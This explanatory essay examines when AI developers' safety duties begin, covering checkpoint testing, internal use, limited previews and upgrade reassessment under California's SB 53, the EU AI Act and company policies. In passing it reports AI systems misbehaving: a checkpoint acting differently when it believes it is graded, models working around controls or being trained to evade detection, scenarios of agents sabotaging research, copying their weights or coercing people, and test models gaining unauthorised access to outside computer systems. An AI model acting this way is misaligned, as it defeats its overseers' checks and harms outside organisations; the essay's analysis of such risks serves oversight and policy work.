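If a checkpoint completes a dangerous task without cheating, the developer knows that the checkpoint has that ability. Anyone who stole the file would have the ability too, and training a later version to refuse wouldn't change the stolen copy. The test result is therefore a sound reason to protect the checkpoint, even though the public product may be safe if the finished model has good safeguards.

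A model's failure at a test task proves much less than its success. Failure can show that the tested checkpoint isn't enough to cause a harm only if the harm requires the task, the attacker has no other way to get it done, and the testers give the model all the help that an attacker could. This means removing its refusals, adding tools, fine-tuning it on similar tasks and allowing many attempts.

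Such tests stop being useful as models improve. One of Anthropic's biology tests asks a model to predict whether altered virus shells will assemble correctly. Anthropic describes this skill as necessary but not sufficient for predicting how new virus shells would behave, so the test is most informative when a model fails it, and Mythos 5.1 beat the reference score. Anthropic also stopped running its older automated tests of AI research ability for Mythos 5.1, because recent models had passed the best human results on many of them. It now relies more on experts' judgments, which take longer and are harder to repeat on every checkpoint.

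To rule out a danger in the finished model, the developer also has to allow for the effects of further training and tools. On day 14, Larch's pre-training compute will still grow fourfold. If post-training and tools add another factor of 5, the total is a factor of 20, over three times the sixfold buffer that Anthropic once used. A test on day 14 could still rule out an ability far beyond what the model can do now. To rule out one that is close, the developer would have to test again after pre-training and once more on the version it plans to release.

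Bad tendencies are harder to rule out than missing abilities. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of independent attempts, testers need about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they see no misbehavior in 300 attempts, they have good evidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Anthropic saw Fable 5.1 work around its controls in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. Even at exactly one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior.

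Running more attempts doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being graded. If the late o3 checkpoint believed that its grader rewarded honesty, testers would keep finding that it broke promises about 9% of the time, however many attempts they ran, and would miss the 87% rate it reached under the opposite belief. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior was fairly open and that OpenAI had noticed it. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behavior, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't show whether this has happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

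## Does use inside the company trigger duties before release?

A developer's own staff are usually the first people to rely on a new model, and they often use it with fewer restrictions than any customer will have. California requires the largest developers to manage the risks of internal use before release, but the public sees little of the result. Anthropic and OpenAI cover some internal use in their own policies. In the EU, lawyers can argue either way about whether a model that has never left the company triggers duties.

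### How an unreleased model can do harm

Someone could steal the model's weights, or an employee could misuse the model. The model could also take harmful actions itself, or speed up the development of its successors so much that the developer's safety work falls behind.

How companies set up their in-house models makes some of this more likely. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, an internal model may be able to change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions. A public chatbot built on the same weights doesn't have this access to the company's servers.

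METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that AI agents inside a company could try to sabotage its research, copy their own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting them. Some of this could happen during training, so a test just before release would come too late. METR points out that work with dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology needs strong security long before anyone uses the results. It also objects to companies building such models in secret, because this exposes the public to a risk they haven't agreed to.

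Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, expect the gap between internal and public models to grow (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). AI researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company, so a company that automates their work can pull further ahead of its rivals. It then has less reason to sell those rivals access to the model that does the work. The best systems might never be released, and a duty that begins at release would never apply to them.

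Stix and colleagues worry most about two outcomes. In the first, a company unknowingly uses a scheming model, meaning one that secretly pursues its own goals, to build and check later models. In the second, a company's research accelerates out of public view until the company has enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions. They recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use begins, limit which staff can use the model, and set up a team and a board to supervise its use. They also recommend that selected officials receive a system card before internal use and that companies draw up emergency plans with governments.

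Both scenarios concern systems more capable than those of early 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal use. The argument about faster research has since become easier to support. As early as February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said this was becoming harder to judge with confidence. Evidence that companies are already relying on scheming models is much weaker.

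### Tests that reached real systems

The clearest recent cases of harm before release come from safety testing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during the company's routine pre-release cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

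One of the models was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, and another was an internal research model roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5. A duty that starts at release would not yet have applied to either.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing the task. It found no attempt to hide their actions and no goals beyond the exercises. The incidents show that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but they don't support the scheming scenario.

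The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in released products, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic later found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In this respect, the tested version was more dangerous than the one customers would get.

It also took Anthropic a long time to find all the cases. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August, after a first search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If the company had written a report on internal risks in the spring, it would have left out the January incident in good faith.

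Fixing the connection wouldn't prevent every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. An unreleased OpenAI model also accessed external systems during the company's internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

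### How long do models stay inside?

Companies seldom say when staff begin using a model, so outsiders have to estimate from other dates how long it was used internally before release. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk, and released it about four weeks later, in September. Opus 4.6 was already in testing in January, and Anthropic had published a system card for it by 10 February.

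Months can pass between the end of training and release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months on testing and further work before releasing it in March 2023.

These examples don't show exactly how long internal use lasts, because testing, further training and everyday use by staff overlap, but they are consistent with the estimate of weeks to months in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. For a model that the company never plans to sell, such as one built for its own research, the period has no natural end.

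### The case against early duties

The main objection to duties before release is that they would burden research. When a company uses a model to run experiments, it is both using the model and developing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* accepts that a badly drawn line between the two could impose duties on ordinary research and discourage useful work. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints for six models. A developer that had to write a risk assessment each time a researcher loaded a checkpoint would have little time for other work.

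Internal models also need different safeguards from public ones. A company knows who its employees are and controls the computers they use, so it can reasonably allow them more freedom. Its safety testers need versions that don't refuse dangerous questions, so requiring full public safeguards inside the company would make their work impossible.

Companies also worry about secrecy, because rivals or thieves could learn from a detailed assessment of an unreleased model what the company plans to release and what is worth stealing.

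OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation for the work it covers. It also reports that securing the company's research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI took these steps anyway because it judged that the risks of internal development and testing were growing.

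The burden on research is a strong argument against imposing duties for every checkpoint. It is much weaker once hundreds of employees depend on a model, or once the model runs experiments without supervision, because an assessment then takes little effort compared with the work the model is doing. The need for secrecy is a reason not to publish everything, but a company can still inform a regulator in confidence. The drawback is that nobody outside can check the company's account.

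### California's confidential summaries

California has chosen confidential reporting. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public transparency report isn't due while only the company's staff use the model. But frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have separate duties for internal use. Their safety frameworks must describe how they:

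- review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally";
- protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders;
- assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so these descriptions become binding. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it.

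Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. The wording doesn't itself require an assessment. The duty to do one has to come from the developer's framework, which also determines how thorough the assessment is.

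The summaries are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them. Legislators had considered making more of this information public. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists the removal of risk assessments for internally used models among the changes to the bill.

The law doesn't define "extensively", so it's hard to say when the review is due. Suppose ten researchers try out a new version of Larch in its first week. A month later, 300 engineers use it every day, and a month after that, it starts training runs without human approval. Use could become extensive at any of these points, depending on whether the developer looks at the number of users, the amount of work or the model's freedom to act. Freedom to act seems the most relevant to safety, because one agent that can start training runs may do more damage than 300 people asking for help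 with their code.

A three-month schedule can also miss a whole period of internal use. If staff start using a model the day after one summary and the company releases it 60 days later, the next summary arrives about a month after the release.

The state then receives only a summary. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that the state doesn't get the underlying test results and can't independently check the summary. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Outside evaluators could provide a stronger check if companies let them in. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a hostile model might escape the company's control, as part of METR's effort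 to assess models that are still secret.

California's incident reporting requirement is narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and must state whether internal use was involved. But theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company whose unreleased model was stolen might not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four incidents would probably fall outside the definition, since the company reported no injuries and no attempt at concealment.

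New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The Act gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew every two years. Officials will be able to learn from the register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are using internally.

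### Is an internal model on the EU market?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the market, and its definition of these models excludes those used for research before then. If Larch's developer only runs experiments on Larch, it has a good argument that the definition doesn't yet apply. The argument is weaker if the developer has begun using Larch to run its business.

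The European Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Larch would probably meet this test if it screened the questions customers send to an older chatbot, even though no customer could use Larch directly.

AI research is a harder case because the word "essential" can be read in two ways. Larch's developer could argue that Larch only helps to build the next product and that the current one would work without it. The Commission could reply that a company whose models write most of its code can no longer provide its service without them.

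Internal models could also come under the Act through its rules for AI systems. An AI system is a model together with the software around it. The Act applies when a company puts a system into service, which can include supplying it for the company's "own use". Under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory passages, a provider that builds its model into a system it puts into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Employees nearly always use a model through other software, so *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that the Act would cover most internal models in working use.

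*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) supports this reading, arguing that the article on the Act's scope does not distinguish between internal and external systems. It also examines two research exceptions. The first covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so it ends when working use begins. The second covers models and systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. The paper argues that this second exception is narrow because other EU law distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. A model built purely to study how neural networks work could qualify, but one that helps build the next commercial model probably couldn't.

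This reading is plausible, but it depends partly on a recital, which helps explain the law but doesn't create duties of its own. The reading also requires some connection to the EU, such as use of the system or its outputs there. A developer that let only its staff in California use Larch could argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

Because the duties for systemic-risk models apply throughout a model's lifecycle, a developer that plans to sell Larch in Europe has good reason to manage the risks of internal use from the start. But this doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model the developer will never sell.

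Even for models the Act covers, the Commission may learn little about internal use. Signatories have to send a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. Until then, regulators mainly see the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

| Rule | First version of Larch, before release | Upgraded Larch, before customers get it |
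|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No internal-use duties, because Larch is below 10^26 operations | Duties once its training passes 10^26, if the developer's revenue is high enough |
| EU AI Act | Unclear, unless internal use counts as placing on the market | Larch is already on the market, so the duties continue |

California's rules don't cover the first version because it hasn't used enough compute. The EU's rules are mostly clear about the upgrade, because the Commission treats it as the same model that customers already have. Neither set of rules clearly covers Larch when it is newest and its developer knows least about it.

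### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The relevant risks are those from automated research and from misalignment in high-stakes settings.

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must also cover internal models that meet a similar test, including at least any model the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic starts using such a model between two reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

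Anthropic's published analysis is more useful to the public than California's confidential summary, even though Anthropic can redact sensitive details. But the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which may be well after staff begin to use the model. This gives the company a reason not to reach it quickly. If Anthropic took 40 days from the start of internal use to decide, the analysis could appear on day 70, when a model released after 60 days of internal use would already be on sale.

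The rule for internal models also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which Anthropic considers when it decides whether a public release needs its own analysis. If an unreleased model became much better at biology but no better at AI research or deception, Anthropic wouldn't have to publish anything about it before release. That makes some sense if only trusted employees can use the model, but anyone who stole it would gain the same ability in biology.

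### OpenAI's policy and the Astra case

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also applies to some internal models, including important AI agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance the state of the art. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company will choose a checkpoint to assess.

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any area needs stronger security while it is still in development. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment". It doesn't list this requirement for self-improvement, the area most closely tied to internal use, but it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model at this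 level can also act on its own for long periods. At Critical, OpenAI promises to apply safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release, and to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document for legal compliance, covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. California's law mentions that risk as one example of the dangers of internal use. The law also appears to cover an employee using an internal model to plan an attack, but OpenAI's description of internal use does not. OpenAI's other rules, such as those on security, may fill part of the gap.

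In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. The announcement came weeks before the release, when California's law would not yet have required a public report on the model.

OpenAI then tightened its internal controls. It required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra projects stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, while others continued under the new rules.

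This was a substantial response, but not a complete halt. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether its new controls met the framework's standard. Outsiders would have found that hard to judge, because the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the September release confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, and listed stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints among the internal protections. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update its rules before any model reached that level.

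## Does a preview or limited release count as release?

Under California's and the EU's rules, a model usually counts as released when the first outside customer gets access, even if the public launch comes later. Duties can begin before a model is open to everyone, and neither law exempts a version because the developer calls it a preview or an experiment. A developer that gives access to 20 business partners in March and to the public in June has normally released the model in March. The cases are harder when outsiders are helping to build or test the model, or when nobody in Europe can use it yet.

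### What counts as release in each law

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination ...", except when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. It sets no minimum number of users and doesn't mention payment.

The developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer above the law's revenue threshold must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can include all of this in a system card.

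The report has to be public even if the model isn't, so a company that wanted to give three customers a secret preview would have to publicly disclose that the model exists. It could redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it would generally have to describe what it left out and why.

This gives developers a reason to describe a preview as an evaluation. Many previews serve more than one purpose, and the law doesn't explain how to decide which is primary. Suppose a bank uses the upgraded Larch to write software and sends the developer a weekly list of Larch's mistakes. This is probably deployment, because the bank mainly wants working software, even though the developer learns something from the lists. Developers also learn from customers' complaints after a full launch, so an exception that covered the bank could cover almost any customer.

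The EU's test is when a model is placed on the market. The AI Act's definition, quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, covers the first time someone supplies a model in the Union as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The channel doesn't matter. The Commission's examples include a download, a chatbot, a phone app, a copy on a customer's own servers and an application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to the model. The Commission also counts some internal use.

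A preview limited to American customers doesn't by itself place a model on the EU market, but one of those customers can bring the model to Europe. If a company in Texas builds Larch into an app and sells the app in France, the Commission will treat Larch as placed on the market, with Larch's developer as the provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly ruling out distribution and use in the EU, for example in the preview contract. If the Texan company still sells the app in France, it becomes the provider and takes on all the duties for a systemic-risk model.

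### Testers, partners, experiments and open weights

Larch's first version is too small for California's law to cover, so the California column below uses the upgrade. The EU column uses the first version because the upgrade would already be on the market.

| Who gets access | Deployed in California? | Placed on the EU market? |
|---|---|---|
| An outside safety tester | No | Probably not |
| A few paying partners | Yes | Yes, if any of them is in the EU |
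| Anyone, free, under the label "experimental" | Almost certainly | Yes, if people in the EU can use it |
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | Yes | Yes |

California's exception clearly covers the safety tester. The EU has no such written exception, but giving the tester access probably doesn't count as placing the model on the market there. A tester hired to find flaws isn't much like a customer, and the Act excludes research done before a model goes on the market. The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues also provides for outside evaluators whose findings go into a report due when the model reaches the market, which would make little sense if their access already counted as market placement. The position changes if the tester keeps its account and starts using Larch to scan clients' software.

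For paying partners, the main uncertainty is geographical. Under California law, giving one partner access is enough to count as release. The same is true under EU law if the partner is in the Union, whether it uses the model through an API or receives a copy on its own servers.

People who use a free experimental chatbot for homework or code are there to get that work done, so the developer would have a weak case for calling the release a public evaluation, even if it learns from their conversations. The EU's exclusion for research wouldn't cover the release either, because it ends once the model is on the market.

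Open weights fit California's definition especially well, since it mentions modification and copying. In the EU, the company that uploads the weights is the provider, even if another company runs the website. Open-source models are exempt from some paperwork, such as technical documentation, unless they are systemic-risk models like Larch. A university that uploads a research model for free may have a better defence, because the EU's test requires commercial activity.

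If duties begin with the first outside customer, the public launch itself triggers fewer of them. California requires a report for a new model or a substantially modified one. If Larch goes from 20 partners to 20 million people with the same weights and safeguards, it is arguably neither. The EU's code comes closer to covering the launch, because signatories must update their report if a material change in the model's use undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. But they must finish the update beforehand only when they deliberately change the model. For a change in use, they have "a reasonable amount of time". It would be safer to write the first report as if the public launch had already happened.

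### Staged access as a safeguard

Developers can limit a release for safety reasons, not only to avoid disclosure. The EU's code lists staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. A developer can admit only vetted users at first, let in more people as it learns from monitoring how the model behaves, and hold back the weights. If the risk proves unacceptable, a signatory to the code must restrict access, withdraw the model or recall it, as necessary.

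A preview can help a developer catch a fault before it does more harm, provided that someone notices and reports it. As an invented example, suppose 50 partners each send Larch 10,000 requests a day for two weeks, or 7 million requests in all. If Larch does something seriously harmful once in a million requests, the developer should expect about seven cases during the preview. If the public then sends 200 million requests a day, the same fault would cause about 200 cases on the first day.

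A limited preview is a better test for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Developers choose preview partners partly because they are unlikely to attack anyone, so two weeks without an incident at 50 banks reveal little about what criminals would try. The developer still needs testers who try to break the safeguards.

In cybersecurity, a limited release can also give defenders time to repair their systems. In July 2026, Google DeepMind restricted access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding software flaws. Two of the company's security leaders said the restriction would give defenders "a head start in finding and fixing critical vulnerabilities" (Quartz, 2026).

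A later model, Gemini 4 Argon, provides some evidence of such a head start. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz used Argon on 19 August 2026 to find a group of flaws called php2shell, nearly two months before Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October. This gave defenders a chance to act first, though it doesn't show that attackers with Argon would have found the same flaws.

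Wiz is also an awkward case for California's test because Google agreed to buy the company in 2025. The law defines "affiliate" to add up a corporate group's revenue, but doesn't specify whether an affiliate counts as a third party. If affiliates don't count, a developer could let a large sister company use a model without deploying it under the law.

The main drawback of staging is that most independent researchers can't examine the model while access is limited. The EU's code partly deals with this. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. A developer generally can't block or delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. A European preview for 20 banks would therefore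 have to include some independent evaluators too.

### Why open weights can't go back a stage

When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through computers it controls, so it can close an account, add a filter or replace the weights. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on hardware the developer doesn't control, where the developer can't see requests or shut the model down. Deleting the original upload doesn't remove the copies, and people who already have them can ignore stricter license terms.

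A developer that releases open weights therefore can't withdraw access later. The code's duty to restrict or recall a dangerous model still applies, but a recall can't reach the copies. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when anyone can download them. The code also lifts this duty for any model less capable than one available for download, so publishing Larch's weights could lift it for other companies' weaker models.

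A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can still release the model in stages, for instance by first offering it through an API for a few months. OpenAI instead staged the release of GPT-2 by size in 2019. In February, it announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller version, citing the danger that people would misuse the full model, for example to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

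Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and of making it harder for other researchers to check its work. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Publishing the small versions first gave researchers time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not undo any of the releases. Staged release also assumes that people can predict a larger model's risks by studying a smaller one, which is doubtful for abilities the smaller model lacks.

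### The EU's allowance for late reports

Signatories of the EU's code normally have to give the Commission's AI Office a full Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith and they provide an interim report without delay.

The interim report has to explain:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins;
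- what would undermine that judgment;
- how it decided to go ahead;
- whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape, for example through a new training technique.

The company can leave the test results, sample outputs, description of the security measures and any reports from outside evaluators for the full report, so the AI Office may see the company's conclusion up to three weeks before it sees most of the evidence. This allowance covers only the report, and the company must still finish the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

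An early preview in Europe also brings other deadlines forward. Signatories must confirm their safety framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A company that offers a French customer early access at short notice could miss this deadline even if its public launch is months away.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, the experimental release

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why the label on a release matters less under the newer rules. Google opened an experimental version to users on 25 March 2025. The model's identifier, "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25", includes that date and is listed in a later edition of Google's model card. The first edition, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the experimental release.

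Critics objected that people were already using Google's most advanced model without any published safety document. Google replied that the release was experimental. In the model card, Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised separate reports on tests for dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", with one "coming soon".

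Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied at the time. If SB 53 had been in force and the model had passed its compute threshold, Google would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments by 25 March. The EU's allowance for late reports would have run out on 15 April, one day before the card appeared, but it covers reports to the AI Office, not public cards.

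### Restricted launches in 2026

By 2026, developers were openly using limited access as a safety measure. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing program, because the model could find and exploit software flaws. According to KIberblick, Google later followed the same pattern. Anthropic published a system card for the preview, so the public could read about the model's dangerous abilities without having access to them.

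Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it Google's strongest model, with advanced abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. After giving access to a first group of cyber defenders, Google planned to extend it through its Fairwind program, whose more than 650 partners include governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms.

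Applicants to Fairwind go through a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the model, and they must log its use and can't share their access. Google said it wanted a cautious rollout. It was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models before release, and it wanted to adjust its safeguards further before making Carbon widely available.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked the model first on the company's general index, with 59 points, on the day it was announced, and noted that only selected users had access. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had ranked Argon on 30 September, during that model's own limited release. Giving a benchmarking company access looks like evaluation, so California's exception should cover it, even though a first-place ranking also advertises the model.

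According to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, Google reported that its model scored 88.2% on finding real software vulnerabilities and that serious misalignment alerts inside Google fell by almost 80%. The company ran the vulnerability test without the safeguards planned for the product, so the score describes the underlying model better than the version sold later. KIberblick points out that nobody outside the program could check Google's claims about the model's behavior.

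Assuming Carbon is above California's compute threshold, giving the defenders access probably counted as deployment. They wanted Carbon to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Google had already set prices for its use. Google could argue that the first stage was mainly for adjusting safeguards, which would count as developing the model. If the access was deployment, the transparency report was due by the time the first defender got access, not at the wider launch.

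The public record leaves some doubt about what Google had published by then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Argon dated 13 October and one for another Gemini model dated 5 November, with none for Carbon in between. Google may still have met any deadline, because California accepts the information in any larger document on the developer's website. For Argon, Google published a separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers trusted access and risk assessments.

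Even after the wider launch on 10 November, according to Keverenge, consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the US.

Google didn't say in October whether Carbon was available in the EU, so outsiders can't tell when it reached the market there. If one of the first defenders was European, that could have been as early as 28 October. A signatory that used the full 15 business days from then could send its complete report as late as 18 November, eight days after Carbon went on sale to consumers.

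## When does a developer's own upgrade need a new assessment?

Most changes developers make to a model after release are small, and repeating the whole assessment for each one would be slow. In the EU's Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so a developer that released an upgrade every month would be testing almost constantly. But if the developer never repeated the assessment, it would eventually be selling a model very different from the one it had tested.

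California requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but lets large developers write their own test for what that means. Under the EU's code, a developer must reassess a model when an upgrade undermines the developer's earlier argument that the risk was acceptable. In both places, whether an upgrade triggers these requirements depends largely on what the developer compares it with.

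### California's undefined phrase

California's SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and they must then follow the test they set. Developers below the law's revenue threshold must also produce the report, but they don't have to say what test they use.

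The statute defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include filters and tools. On that reading, a developer could substantially modify a model without changing its weights. But the statute's provision on counting training compute mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of further training.

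Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe their training data. It defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. SB 53 doesn't adopt this definition, though a court might look to it for guidance. The definition would almost certainly cover an upgrade as big as Larch's first one, which added 45% to the model's compute. It's less helpful for small updates, because "materially" is about as vague as "substantially".

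Developers' own documents don't settle when an upgrade needs a new assessment either. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and uses it to comply with SB 53. The framework contains no test for "substantially modified", and its rules on updating reports cover only models that fall under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI does promise to publish details of its assessments "when a model launches". The missing test won't matter much if OpenAI treats every upgrade as a launch, because customers will get a report each time. Otherwise, outsiders have no standard for judging whether the upgrades it leaves out needed a new assessment.

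Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic wants developers to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", again without defining "substantially modified".

### How small upgrades add up

Suppose Larch's developer fully assesses the upgraded Larch and then releases five more versions, each 8% better than the one before on a test of hacking skills. The gains compound:

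1.08^5 ≈ 1.47

Suppose a developer's framework counts any gain of 25% or more as substantial, and the fifth version of its system is 47% better than the one it assessed.

| Upgrade | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the assessed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% |
| 4 | 8% | 36% |
| 5 | 8% | 47% |

No upgrade ever needs a new assessment if the developer compares each version with the previous one, but the third upgrade does if the developer compares each version with the last one it fully assessed. The third upgrade then becomes the new baseline, and the fifth is 17% better than it.

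More generally, if each upgrade brings a gain of g and the threshold is T, a new assessment is due after n upgrades, where n is the smallest whole number that satisfies

(1 + g)^n ≥ 1 + T

If each upgrade is compared only with the previous version, a developer can keep upgrading indefinitely without a new assessment, as long as each gain g stays below the threshold T. With one 8% upgrade a month, Larch would be about 2.5 times as good after a year without being reassessed. A developer could also avoid an assessment deliberately by splitting one large upgrade into five smaller ones.

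Upgrades of this size can come quickly. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by 8% in about 12 days and by 47% in two months.

Small gains are also hard to measure. Suppose the assessed version solves 50% of 200 test tasks and the first upgrade solves 54%. With so few tasks, chance typically shifts the difference between two scores by about 5 points, so the testers couldn't tell whether the upgrade had improved anything. By the fifth upgrade, the score would be about 73%, a gain too large to attribute to chance. Besides making the change harder to ignore, comparing each upgrade with the assessed version therefore makes it easier to detect.

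With a fixed baseline, even a small upgrade can trigger a new assessment. If Larch has already gained 24% since its last assessment, a further upgrade of 1% triggers another. The new assessment covers every change since the last one, and customers will be using all of them, so it is warranted even if the team responsible for the 1% upgrade may feel that its change is too small to deserve one.

The percentages are a simplification, because an upgrade can improve some abilities much more than others. An upgrade could improve Larch by 2% on average but by 60% at virology. To catch this, a developer has to track each dangerous ability separately.

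### The American rule for medical devices

Medical device makers in the United States face the same problem. Before selling most moderate-risk devices, they send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a notice called a 510(k) and wait for the agency to clear the device. They need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Under 2017 FDA guidance, a maker should compare a changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared and consider the cumulative effect of every change since then. Small changes that each seem harmless can therefore require a new notice when combined.

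The FDA can also clear some changes in advance. A maker describes the changes it plans and how it will test them, and changes within the plan don't need a new notice. This suits frequently updated software.

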